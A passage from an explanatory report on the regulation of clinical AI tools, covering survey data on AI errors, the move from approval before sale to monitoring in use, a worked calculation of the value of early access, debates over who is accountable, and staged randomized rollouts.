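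ECRI asked 124 people, mostly hospital safety and quality leaders, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one percent said yes, 34% said no, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small and not random, but if a third of safety leaders can't tell whether they have seen an error, a low number of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

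### Proof before or after approval

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, observes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. A good argument for this is that no test before sale can show how a model will perform at a hospital that hasn't installed it, or in future years. Requiring more such tests also delays devices that work. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, lists delays to lifesaving devices among the harms that regulation can cause, and notes that the FDA's review before sale doesn't reveal some unpredictable behavior.

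The main objection is that the first patients bear the risk of a model whose performance nobody knows. Monitoring is supposed to limit that risk, but Harvey thinks the shift will benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and it is properly funded. When the UK commission reported, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which had done research for it, said the "real test" would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. The government has promised AI Airlock £1.2 million a year until 2029, but that money pays for the program itself, not for monitoring in hundreds of hospitals.

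The value of early access depends on how quickly monitoring catches a bad tool. Suppose a regulator could let a tool into use two years before a full trial is finished, and the tool would prevent 20 deaths a year if it works but cause 20 a year if it doesn't. Early access then saves 40 lives if the tool works. If monitoring would catch a bad tool after six months, the tool would cause 10 deaths, so early access saves lives on average when the tool has more than a 20% chance of working. If nobody would notice for two years, a bad tool would cause 40 deaths, and the chance of it working would have to be above 50% for early access to be worthwhile.

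The case for early access therefore depends on how good the monitoring is, and six months is optimistic for one hospital. The hospital in the earlier example needed seven months to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity. Hospitals that pooled their results could detect such a fall sooner. A regulator could reasonably refuse early access until the manufacturer and the first hospitals have agreed who pays for monitoring and what result would end the trial period.

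There is also disagreement about who should be responsible. In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals urged the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. That is plausible for the model itself, but a company can't see from its own offices that a laboratory feed has failed or that nurses have stopped reading the alerts. The UK commission proposed sharing responsibility, with contracts that set out what each side must do.

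Models that academic medical centers build and use themselves may deserve separate treatment. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to write specific rules for these models, so that they are neither unregulated nor subject to the rules for commercial devices. Requiring less evidence before use is easier to defend for these models because their training data come from the hospital where they will be used. But the models can still drift, and the people checking them may be the ones who built them.

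Real-world use doesn't automatically produce good evidence, because patients' outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A regulator could get much better evidence from a staged rollout by randomly choosing which of the ready hospitals start first and comparing their patients' outcomes with those at hospitals still waiting. Patients at the first hospitals would get early access to the model, and the comparison would show whether it was helping them.
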